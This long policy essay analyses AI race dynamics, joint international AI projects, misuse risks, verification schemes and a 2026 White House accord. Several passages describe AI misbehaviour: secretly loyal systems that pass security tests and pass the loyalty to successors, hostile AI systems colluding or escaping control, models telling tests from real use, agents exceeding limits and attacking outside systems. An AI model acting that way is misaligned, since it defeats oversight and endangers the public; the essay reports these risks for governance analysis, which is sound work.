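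Payment alone may not keep the laggard out of the race. While the laggard did no research, the gap would grow until the leader had no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to return to the race. In some versions of the model, the deal holds even when one side can't observe the other's research, for instance because accidents are so harmful that secret work isn't worthwhile.

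The gap between today's leading companies is probably too small for this deal. Anthropic and OpenAI have traded first place so often that neither has much reason to accept second place permanently. The deal is more plausible between a leader and a developer several months behind, although nobody can convert the model's units into months. The laggard must also be able to tolerate losing, so a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy it will not accept the deal in return for last year's algorithms.

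Stafford and Trager use the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is probably part of the reason, as are alliances that offered nuclear protection. The effect of the civilian help is disputed, since some studies find that countries that received it were more likely to pursue weapons.

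### Why the Baruch Plan failed and Intelsat held

An earlier attempt at joint control of nuclear technology failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to the plants that could make material for bombs. The authority would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

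The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council never adopted the plan, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

The sequence was a serious problem because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. In Stafford and Trager's terms, the laggard would have surrendered its threat to resume the race before it received what it wanted. The Soviet Union was also only three years from a working bomb, perhaps too close to settle for second place. Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme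 in August 1945 and would have had to trust foreign inspectors.

Intelsat had an easier task because its founders were allies. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology. The United States could have built a network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries and needed other states to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. Members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. The founders signed interim agreements two years after the American law that began the process, and left the hardest questions for later. The network covered the globe by 1969.

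The United States kept its side of the bargain when its lead shrank. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the US vote at 40 per cent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat. Intelsat held a near-monopoly for more than a decade, which Forethought counts as a success. Domestic and regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables brought competition, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

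This is encouraging evidence that a dominant country will share control of a valuable technology, but it tells us little about whether sharing would work for a dangerous one. The Soviet Union stayed outside and launched a rival satellite network in 1971, which harmed nobody, but a rival that built superintelligence a few years late could still cause a catastrophe. Armed forces also had separate satellite systems for their secrets, whereas the same AGI could plan both a factory and a war.

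### How a joint project could break down

A member might leave the project once it had learned enough to build its own system. Hausenloy and colleagues would bind scientists with non-compete clauses and divide the work so that few of them saw all of it. Forethought would split the encrypted model weights among the founders, so that using them required the consent of two-thirds, and would exclude countries that broke the training ban from AI trade. The technology-sharing deal is a neater solution, because a laggard that receives only older discoveries is no closer to the leader when it leaves than when it joined. These measures could keep a small member from leaving, but they seem less likely to keep the United States, which would have half of the project's data centres, most of the experienced companies and less to fear from a trade ban.

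**Leaks.** Bostrom thinks a civilian international laboratory would find it very hard to keep secrets, because its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. Forethought would address this by starting with a small group, including the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence, and giving later members more limited access. MAGIC would isolate its computers from the internet, watch its staff closely and threaten to imprison those who leaked. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that secrets can be kept. It is a poor example, because Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from inside the project. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralising research in this way would probably slow progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten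 coordinated laboratories as a compromise.

**Deadlock.** Intelsat lowered the threshold for some important decisions from 12.5 to 8.5 points of outside support if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the Europeans could delay a decision but couldn't block it forever. Forethought would avoid most deadlocks by letting a simple majority decide, which in practice means the United States. MAGIC would stop building if it couldn't prove its systems safe, so a dispute over the evidence should halt the work. Forethought's plan requires a two-thirds vote for deployment, but its draft treaty doesn't list starting a larger training run among the major decisions. Unless members put limits on training into the project's safety policy, which also needs a two-thirds vote, the United States could speed up over everyone else's objections.

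**Control by the host state.** The country hosting the computers could seize them when AGI was near. Forethought would give the leaders of all founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres. In Bostrom's version, a data centre would run only while enough countries kept sending it coded approvals. With nine countries and a minimum of four approvals, shutting it down would take six countries. He would also spread data centres abroad and rely on influential shareholders to resist a seizure. Hausenloy and colleagues would put MAGIC in a neutral country such as Singapore, but a small host might not be able to defend it against a great power.

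Kill switches work only if the host can't remove them or copy the model first. Encryption protects stored weights, but they must be decrypted to run the model, probably in a data centre that the host's soldiers can enter. Forethought includes split weights only if they are technically feasible. These safeguards would make a seizure slower and more visible, giving other members time to object. They would not stop a government that was willing to break the treaty and had engineers ready to replace the safeguards, so the danger of concentrated power remains.

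**A race with those left out.** A joint project that excluded China could start an arms race. Even friendly countries can be left out. In 2025 the European Commission announced its own "CERN for AI", and Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reported that Switzerland, which hosts the original CERN, might not be allowed to join because it is outside the EU. Excluding Switzerland would be unfair, but it wouldn't start an arms race.

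Forethought would invite China to join later and leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. Countries that stop frontier training would get cheap access to the project's models, a little equity and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that continue would lose all AI-related trade with members. But China would give up its own frontier developers for a small vote in a project that the United States controls. It would also have to trust the promise about sovereignty after the project had built AI powerful enough to violate it. If China refused, members might use their larger training runs to pull further ahead, which Katzke and Futerman expect would provoke sabotage or war.

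Bostrom replies that every realistic alternative has the same problem, and that rivals would have even stronger reasons to race against a purely American project. He is probably right about a government project that offers foreigners nothing. But a consortium of America's allies may not frighten China any less than several competing American companies do now, because it would combine their chips and put nine governments behind them.

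## Which arrangement best prevents misuse?

A joint project has to protect its model from foreign spies and also from its own host government. An arrangement can be good at one and bad at the other, because people can come to misuse an AI system in three different ways:

- Customers may misuse a system that its developer lets them use.
- Thieves may steal a model's weights, or copy the model by distillation, and run it without the developer's safeguards.
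- Controllers, such as a company's executives or the officials in charge of a national project, may misuse a system they already run.

Having fewer developers usually reduces misuse by customers and thieves, because they have fewer places to look for a dangerous system. But it makes the people who control a developer more dangerous, because fewer outsiders have a comparable system that could help them notice or resist abuse.

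### Customers who can go elsewhere

When several rivals offer models, a criminal refused by one can try another, so criminals can get whatever the least careful developer allows. They can also split a job between developers. If a hacker uses one company's model to map a hospital's network and another's to write the code to break in, neither company sees the whole plan. A single developer would see both requests and could ban the hacker from the only leading model available.

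But if a lone developer wrongly refused a hospital's security team, the team would have nowhere else to go. Several developers could get much of the same protection if a common rule made them check high-risk customers' identities and warn each other about customers they ban. Without such a rule, a developer that checks carefully may lose business to one that doesn't.

### The arithmetic of theft

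Suppose that each developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing its best model to thieves in any year, and that the thefts are independent. With n developers, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

| Developers | At least one theft in a year | At least one theft in five years | Yearly risk per developer that would match one developer at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 41% | 10% |
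| 3 | 27% | 79% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 93% | 2.1% |

By this arithmetic, a single project looks much safer than three companies, but that advantage disappears if its greater value to thieves raises its yearly risk to 27 per cent. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that concentrating technology creates "irresistible honeytraps" for attackers. Hadshar and Davidson also expected attackers to have a stronger motive to steal from a single project, but they expected it to have better security too.

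If the thieves who now divide their efforts among three companies all targeted one, and its defences were no better than before, its risk of theft would rise to 27 per cent. A merger therefore reduces theft only if it improves the defences enough to outweigh both this concentration of attacks and any extra thieves drawn by the bigger prize.

Thefts from different developers may not be independent, because companies use much of the same software and rent from the same cloud providers, so one method of attack may work on all of them. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that five developers share the same weakness, so that thieves get all of their models or none. The chance of at least one theft falls from 41 to 25 per cent, but the chance of losing all five models rises from 1 in 100,000 to 5 per cent. The chance of at least one theft matters more for misuse, because a thief gains little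 from a second model of the same kind.

Security also varies between developers, and thieves look for the weakest. If two developers each have a 5 per cent risk of theft in a year and a third has a 30 per cent risk, the chance of at least one theft that year is 37 per cent. Reducing the third developer's risk to 5 per cent would lower that chance to 14 per cent. A common security standard might achieve this without a merger.

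### Models that anyone can download

If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. In the formula, publication counts as a theft with a probability of 100 per cent. How well other developers guard systems with the same abilities then makes no difference.

The leading developers therefore control only the abilities that open-weight models still lack. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by six to seven months. If that holds, by about March or April 2027 people will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Merging the American developers would not prevent this, since Chinese companies publish some of the best open models. A rule against publishing such models would have to bind those companies too, so the Chinese government would have to agree to it.

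Such a rule would also have a drawback, because published weights protect people against controllers who want to keep powerful AI to themselves. Whether that protection is worth the danger depends on the type of harm. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, so a six-month delay is valuable against hackers. It is less useful against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone usually takes much longer.

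### Restricted access in 2026

A leading developer can decide who gets to use its models' most dangerous abilities until open models match them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did this most visibly with cybersecurity abilities.

In June, Anthropic restored selected organisations' access to its Mythos model after the US government gave permission, according to Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Officials therefore had a say in who could use a model that a private company owned and ran. In September, OpenAI prepared a broad release of GPT-6 Astra but limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Fried reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) links the company's caution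 to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI also made GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit software flaws for authorised research. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, early users include Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. By default, their requests must come from approved networks, and OpenAI monitors whether the model's actions match the customer's authority. In tests without the usual safety instructions, the model exceeded its permitted limits in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor. These results are reassuring about the model's behaviour, but they do not show whether every customer is honest.

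A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some idea of what these limits hold back. AISI switched off the safeguards of three OpenAI models and had them attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, down from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

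The test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, recent software updates were missing and one important Windows protection was off. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Still, at $168 a run, cost will stop very few criminals. AISI points to safeguards and monitoring as barriers to using this ability in real attacks, but someone running an open-weight model at home can remove the safeguards and escape the developer's monitoring.

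Restricting access therefore helps most if defenders use the delay to fix flaws. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. The model also helped them write working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to the software's maintainers, with proposed fixes. Independent evidence for these results is limited, but if users patch a flaw before open models catch up, later attackers can't use it. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for public agencies and essential services that couldn't otherwise afford it.

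Companies can vet customers without merging. OpenAI and Anthropic each run a programme for vetted security customers while competing with each other, and with Google, for their business. But each company sets its own conditions, and a competitor could win customers by vetting them less strictly.

### AI-enabled coups

Restricted access leaves the strongest abilities with a developer's staff, its chosen customers and the officials who approve them. Vetting customers does not prevent misuse by the people who do the vetting.

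Seizing power has always taken many people. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers to occupy the capital and civil servants to keep the country running, and they may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do this work, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

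A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. Competition between developers may do little to prevent this, because a leader can buy from another company if one refuses. Having the army, the police and the ministries all use different suppliers helps more, because the leader would then need more than one supplier to cooperate. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Laws on how officials may use AI probably matter more here than the number of companies.

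Another mechanism is secret loyalty, which Hadshar and Davidson also feared in a single project. For example, military robots secretly loyal to a company's executives could pass every security test, then turn on the government once the army had deployed them. Having more developers means more executives might try this, but each developer supplies a smaller share of the country's systems, and outside experts are easier to find. The danger grows once AI does most AI research, because a system with a secret loyalty could build the same loyalty into its successors. In a single project, every later system might inherit it.

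The number of developers matters most for the risk of exclusive access, in which insiders might have systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup. If a competitor is seven weeks behind, the insiders have about seven weeks before somebody outside has similar abilities. An eighteen-month lead would give a careful developer enough time for a year of safety work, but it would also give dishonest insiders eighteen months to exploit their advantage.

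Adding developers still adds people who might attempt a coup. Suppose the leaders of each developer have a 5 per cent chance of attempting one, and a lone developer's attempt would succeed half the time. The risk of a successful coup is then 2.5 per cent with one developer. Five developers are safer only if each attempt has less than about a 10 per cent chance of success. That seems plausible while they are evenly matched, but much less so once one of them pulls far ahead. An attempted coup might also let an AI system with goals of its own take power, since the plotters would have replaced many of the people who could have noticed and stopped it.

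Davidson and his co-authors also want developers to set rules against misuse by their own leaders, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups. A single project could do all this, and could give the courts and the legislature their own access, but its leaders would be well placed to take that access away. A few developers under common rules on security and customer checks therefore look like the best protection against misuse overall. The rules can offset much of the extra risk from customers and thieves, and close rivals limit what whoever controls any one developer can do.

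### The case for many centres of power

Some writers would go further and spread advanced AI among many organisations. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that an organisation with ultimate power encourages a ruthless struggle to lead it, which the worst people are likely to win. It also raises the concern that a lone developer would overlook dangerous faults, since public use has often revealed what a company's own testers missed. But it accepts that many groups could become able to threaten civilisation if advanced biotechnology and hacking tools spread. It concludes only that arrangements with many centres of power deserve more study than they get.

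The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a related argument about AI systems that seek power for themselves. In a draft paper, they ask how likely one such system is to end up dominating all the others, which they call the *polarity problem*. The poles are the AI systems, not their developers.

They imagine that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being *aligned*, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. People might also keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

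The example relies on there being many systems. With five, the chance that none is aligned is 59 per cent, if each system's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. The result also depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect people, as a calculation for one and five systems shows.

| Aligned systems needed for a good outcome | One system, 10% likely to be aligned | Five systems, each 10% likely | One system, 90% likely | Five systems, each 90% likely |
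|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 41% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| A majority | 10% | 0.9% | 90% | 99% |
| All of them | 10% | 0.001% | 90% | 59% |

If one aligned system can protect everybody, five are better than one whatever the odds that each is aligned. If it takes a majority, five are better only when each system is more likely than not to be aligned, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine the opposite case. If a single hostile system can cause a catastrophe despite the others, extra systems always make things worse. The 41 per cent in the top row comes from the same formula as the 41 per cent risk of theft from five developers, because both are the chance of something happening at least once. More developers raise that chance, but its importance depends on whether one occurrence is enough to decide the outcome.

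### Systems that fail or act together

The calculation assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. But developers use similar training methods and data, and some train their models on competitors' outputs. If the usual method for aligning AI has a hidden flaw, all five systems may have it. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a common cause determines whether all five are aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned falls from 41 to 25 per cent. If that chance is 100 per cent, five systems offer no more protection than one. Using different methods would help, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that this would also make it harder to align all the systems with one strategy.

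*Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites seL4, a small piece of software at the core of some secure computer systems, as an encouraging example. Its designers gave each component access only to what it needs and proved mathematically that the components stay isolated, so an intruder who breaks into one doesn't gain access to the rest. This is a good principle for building a system, but it is harder to apply to an industry, because no designer decides what a competitor's AI can access, and rival companies' systems already interact over the internet.

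Separate systems may also collude. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the systems won't settle their conflicts by bargaining, because the leader could promise to leave a weaker system alone and then attack it later. They accept that if bargaining worked, more systems would probably survive. But nine hostile systems might survive by agreeing to divide the world among themselves, leaving people with whatever the one aligned system could obtain for them. The Foresight Institute's essay suggests that AI systems able to read each other's code could check whether a partner will keep an agreement, which would make agreements easier to reach, including agreements against people.

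### When attack is easier than defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two systems, in which the leader can permanently disable the follower unless the follower has built a defence in time. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how far the follower is behind the leader. The model assumes that both systems take the same time to become capable of attack or defence, so that time cancels out. Because the follower starts later, the leader has an advantage even if attack and defence take equally long. If the lag were seven weeks, the recent median lead between models, and the follower could build a defence in three days, the follower would survive only if the leader's attack took more than 52 days.

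In one of the paper's examples, the lag is probably measured in months while attacks and defences take days, and the chance that a single system wins is at least 92 per cent. Extra rivals make a complete victory harder. If the leader had an independent 92 per cent chance against each, it would defeat all its rivals 72 per cent of the time if there were four and 47 per cent if there were nine. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. But if the same flaw lets the leader through every rival's defences, its chance stays at 92 per cent however many rivals there are.

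Even if several systems survive, they may fight for years, and people could die as a result. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if lasting conflict were likely enough, taking a single chance on one dominant system could be safer. They also doubt that encouraging more AGI projects would make people safer overall. More projects would make it harder for humanity to decide never to build power-seeking AI, and harder to detect and disable such a system before it escaped control. Their argument is mainly about what would be preferable once such systems exist, so it gives little support for adding developers now.

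Attackers have the advantage in computer security when both sides invest little. If a program has 100 flaws and attacker and defender each find one at random, the defender will have fixed the flaw the attacker found only 1 per cent of the time. A defender who has fixed 95 of them will stop 95 per cent of attackers who find a single flaw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more confident about giving defenders a head start, for example with tools that find and patch flaws automatically, because these would also make it harder for a hostile AI to overpower people. Security teams can use the delay from restricted access to find and patch flaws whether there is one leading developer or ten.

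## How can a proposed arrangement be tested?

Labels such as "consortium" and "common rule" cover very different schemes, so a government has to examine a proposal's terms. American officials already do this for foreign investment. When an investment could threaten national security, CFIUS, a government committee, can negotiate conditions with the companies. A former CFIUS negotiator explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that by law these conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

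An AI arrangement also has to cope with new rivals, thieves and the people who run it, and the eight criteria below cover these dangers too. The criteria combine arguments from the literature on great powers, AI races, joint projects and misuse, but no single work proposes all eight.

### Eight criteria

| Question | Evidence of a pass | Evidence of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover every developer able to race? | It binds everyone who could catch up during the planned delay | A developer that close to the leader remains free to continue |
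| Does each member do better by staying than by leaving? | Members give up their own separate projects | A strong member could leave with its staff and chips and lose little |
| Would a breach be seen before it pays? | In drills, inspectors find planted breaches before a cheat could gain a decisive lead | Rivals learn of a new system only when it goes on sale |
| What follows a breach? | A named body must act by a set date, and the penalty exceeds the gain | Members decide afterwards, or the only penalty is criticism |
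| Does it survive a new entrant or a change of leader? | The terms bind newcomers, and members still comply after losing first place | It depends on one company's lead or one official's promise |
| Does it keep models from thieves and abusers? | Hired hackers fail to steal the weights, and every member checks high-risk customers | One member has weak security, or publishes a model with the same abilities |
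| Who can stop the controller? | A court, legislature or other member can halt training, and the controller can't remove that power | Every check reports to the controller |
| What state of affairs is left if it collapses? | Nobody is better placed to dominate than before, and safety knowledge has grown | One member keeps the best model, or everyone resumes the race with more chips |

The second criterion is hard to check from outside because a company or government can bargain for better terms by exaggerating how easily it could leave. Its actions are better evidence than its statements. For example, a member that builds a large data centre outside the arrangement, or keeps its best researchers out of a joint project, may be preparing to leave.

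The fifth criterion matters sooner than it would in an arrangement between states. At the recent rate, the leading company would change seven or eight times in two years. A company that joined while it was leading might therefore be third when it next had to decide whether to comply.

For the last criterion, Gan's model of the race suggests what could follow a failed pause. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, whatever developers use it for. After a year's pause they would have four times as much, and because research speed rises with the square root of computing power, the race would resume at twice its former speed. They would also have another year of safety research to make the later stages less dangerous. A collapse would be most dangerous if the developers had stockpiled chips and learned little about safety.

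Some of the criteria conflict. Inspectors with deep access will notice a breach sooner, but each inspector is one more person who could leak a company's secrets. If a body is strong enough to punish any developer, somebody must also be able to stop that body. Counting how many criteria an arrangement meets would be misleading, because one that met seven could still fail completely if it left out the fastest developer.

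### How soon must somebody notice a breach?

Suppose several equally advanced developers agree to stop capability research, and one secretly continues at its old speed. It gains one month of lead for each month that nobody notices. After the others find out, they may need more time to make it stop. The table compares the lead it gains with three guesses at how large a lead would decide the race.

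| Breach seen after | Breach ends | Lead gained | If 2 months decide the race | If 4 months decide it | If 12 months decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | At once | 1 month | In time | In time | In time |
| 1 month | 2 months later | 3 months | Too late | In time | In time |
| 6 months | At once | 6 months | Too late | Too late | In time |
| 6 months | 6 months later | 12 months | Too late | Too late | Too late |

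Detection after one month is soon enough in all three cases if the others can end the breach at once. Detection after six months is soon enough only if it takes a very long lead to decide the race. A slow response can waste the benefit of quick detection, so the first test of any monitoring scheme is whether

time to notice + time to stop the breach < decisive lead − lead the cheat already had

If a four-month lead would decide the race and the cheater was already two months ahead, the others have less than two months to find the breach and end it.

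This determines how often inspections are needed. If breaches begin at random times and inspectors never miss one, yearly inspections find a breach after six months on average and twelve at worst. To bring the average down to one month, inspectors would have to come every two months. They could come less often if the agreement only slowed everyone to half speed, because a developer that cheated by working at full speed would then gain only half a month of lead per month.

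Nobody knows how long a lead would have to be to be decisive, and there may be no sharp threshold. In Gan's model, a developer's chance of winning rises steadily with its lead. If one of three equally advanced developers secretly gained a one-month lead, its chance would rise from 33 to 35 per cent. A six-month lead would raise it to 44 per cent. Rivals might tolerate the risk of a secret one-month lead, but probably not a six-month one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can break down if new systems stay hidden for too long.

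### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can find large data centres fairly easily. Satellite images show the buildings and cooling equipment during construction, and the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 300-megawatt site can run at most 200,000 chips.

It is much harder to tell what the chips in a data centre are doing than to see that the data centre has been built. Under the common rule in Gan's model, developers would move nearly half their computing power from research to serving customers. The buildings would look the same from above and might use about as much electricity. A limit on building data centres is therefore easier to verify than a limit on the research done inside them, but it also restricts ordinary customers.

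Some governments require developers to report large training runs. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model. A large data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would reach that threshold in about three days. Officials learn from the notification that a large model exists, but they depend mainly on the developer's own records to know how it was made.

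Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such records in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors could then collect snapshots from a sample of chips and repeat parts of the run to check that the training described in the transcript produced those weights. Governments would also track the sale of advanced chips, so that nobody could assemble a secret cluster.

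The scheme would need help from chip makers, and inspectors would have to see valuable secrets or rely on methods that keep those secrets hidden. It would also work best for large training runs. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), progress increasingly comes from techniques applied after initial training and from letting models use more computing power when they answer. A rule that counted only the initial run would miss much of it.

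Testing the finished model doesn't fully solve the problem. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities. Timing is another weakness. An executive order President Trump signed in June asks for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month may be enough to find some faults, but by then a rival that trained its model in secret already has a lead.

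In late 2026, an outsider can estimate the size of a developer's data centres and test its released models. Outsiders still need the developer's cooperation to learn how much computing power goes to research or how good the unreleased models are. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators this cooperation but have so far not given them full employee-like access.

### The White House accord as a test case

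On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Amazon's founder and executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir came to the meeting but did not sign.

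The signatories endorsed four layers of controls and audits for each company:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
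- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The strength of the companies' commitment is open to dispute. The former CFIUS negotiator objects that they wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and says that no government lawyer would accept those words in a binding agreement. But the closing passage, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds that the companies "are committed to doing this". Neither wording gives anyone a right to enforce the accord. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties, supervising agency or certification process. When reporters asked about it, Trump said that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as quoted in Scribner, Mills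 and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

The administration has since added some detail. Its AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December the task force met the signatories and they agreed on the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make it easier to see which companies are late, but there is still no penalty.

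Applying the eight criteria to the accord gives mixed results:

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Fails for a long delay | Five of the ten developers within twelve months of the leader in August signed, and none of the four Chinese ones did |
| Staying or leaving | Passes, for now | Membership restricts companies very little, while leaving would look bad |
| Seeing a breach | Fails so far | The companies have no common auditor or test method and need not publish results |
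| Response to a breach | Fails | There is no penalty, and nobody outside the company has to act |
| New entrants and leaders | Unclear | Newcomers could adopt the same terms, but nothing obliges them to |
| Thieves and abusers | Passes in part | Controls must address dangerous abilities, but no layer explicitly requires protection of model weights |
| Stopping the controller | Fails | The board committee belongs to the company, and the auditor can't block a release |
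| State after a collapse | Passes | Each company would keep its own models, much as before |

The accord does best on the tests where its terms require the least of the companies. It includes no delay. If the aim were only a four-month delay, its coverage would look better, because the two developers inside that window in August both signed.

Sanger (2026) reports in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the companies also committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. That would help with detection, but the wording The Western Journal quotes mentions only an external auditor or evaluator.

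### Can audits help if the race continues?

Gan examines the accord using his model of racing developers and concludes that it would not slow them down. Each company would still choose its own research speed and would gain as much as before by arriving first. In the model, audits can reduce risk only by getting companies to do more safety work or by making that work more productive.

Even if every developer gave safety five times as much computing power, the risk of catastrophe from the race would still be 54 per cent, down from 75. Adding a common rule on speed would cut it to about 4 per cent. The risk would also remain high if developers learned 25 per cent more from each month of safety research. It would fall to 63 per cent if they kept to their old speed, but they would speed up because the work was less dangerous, so it would fall only to 66 per cent. In the cases Gan calculates, faster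 racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit.

These results assume that audits leave the commercial prize unchanged. Audits could weaken the incentive to hurry if customers avoided companies with bad reports, as in Cimpeanu and colleagues' model of an ordinary software market. But customers would have to see the reports, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish them. Gan also doesn't estimate how well the audits would work. He concludes that even good audits would leave the companies racing.

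The best defence of the accord is that it addresses what went wrong in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test attacked outside systems. A company has good reason to prevent such attacks whatever its rivals do, so voluntary controls could help even if the race continues. An external auditor might notice a badly isolated test that the company's staff had missed. The National Law Review argues that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, while independent assessment can adapt as the technology changes. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a significant positive step" because the major American developers had all accepted several layers of review.

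The accord may also be easier to defend in court than a joint slowdown, because it doesn't limit anyone's output. Gan notes that the signatories' regular meetings to set standards could still raise antitrust concerns. The signatories suggested that it might later make sense to turn the four layers into law.

This defence is convincing on careless testing, but it offers little against racing. Making the four layers compulsory would improve the accord on the third and fourth criteria, yet each company could still train as fast as it liked. The coming months should show whether the audits affect what companies do. It would be encouraging if a company published an unfavourable audit or delayed a release because of one. If every auditor reported privately and every release went ahead on schedule, the public could not tell whether the audits had changed anything.

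### What can each method of testing show?

Formal models are most useful for finding which assumptions an argument depends on. When Gan assumes a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe at full speed, the contest for the prize explains 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, and developers' disregard for the danger to others explains the rest. When he assumes a 25 per cent risk, the contest explains 44 per cent. (Both figures are averages over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, because the order changes the result.) A government deciding whether to share the prize or make developers pay for the danger would therefore get different advice depending on the assumed risk, which nobody can measure.

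Other results are less sensitive to the model's assumptions. Doubling the length of the takeoff period from 18 to 36 months lowers the risk under a common rule only from 6 to 4 per cent. A result that holds under many such changes deserves more trust, but it could still be wrong if the model leaves out something important, such as foreign rivals.

Laboratory experiments can show how real people respond when researchers change one condition at a time. They can also contradict plausible theories, as when Fernández Domingos and Han found that a higher risk of a setback didn't make participants more careful. A similar experiment could test the third criterion by hiding each player's moves from the opponent for one round in some races and six in others. If players cheated much more with the longer delay, that would support frequent inspections. But the participants would be students or online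 volunteers playing for small sums, so the results can't show how a board would act when its company or the world is at stake.

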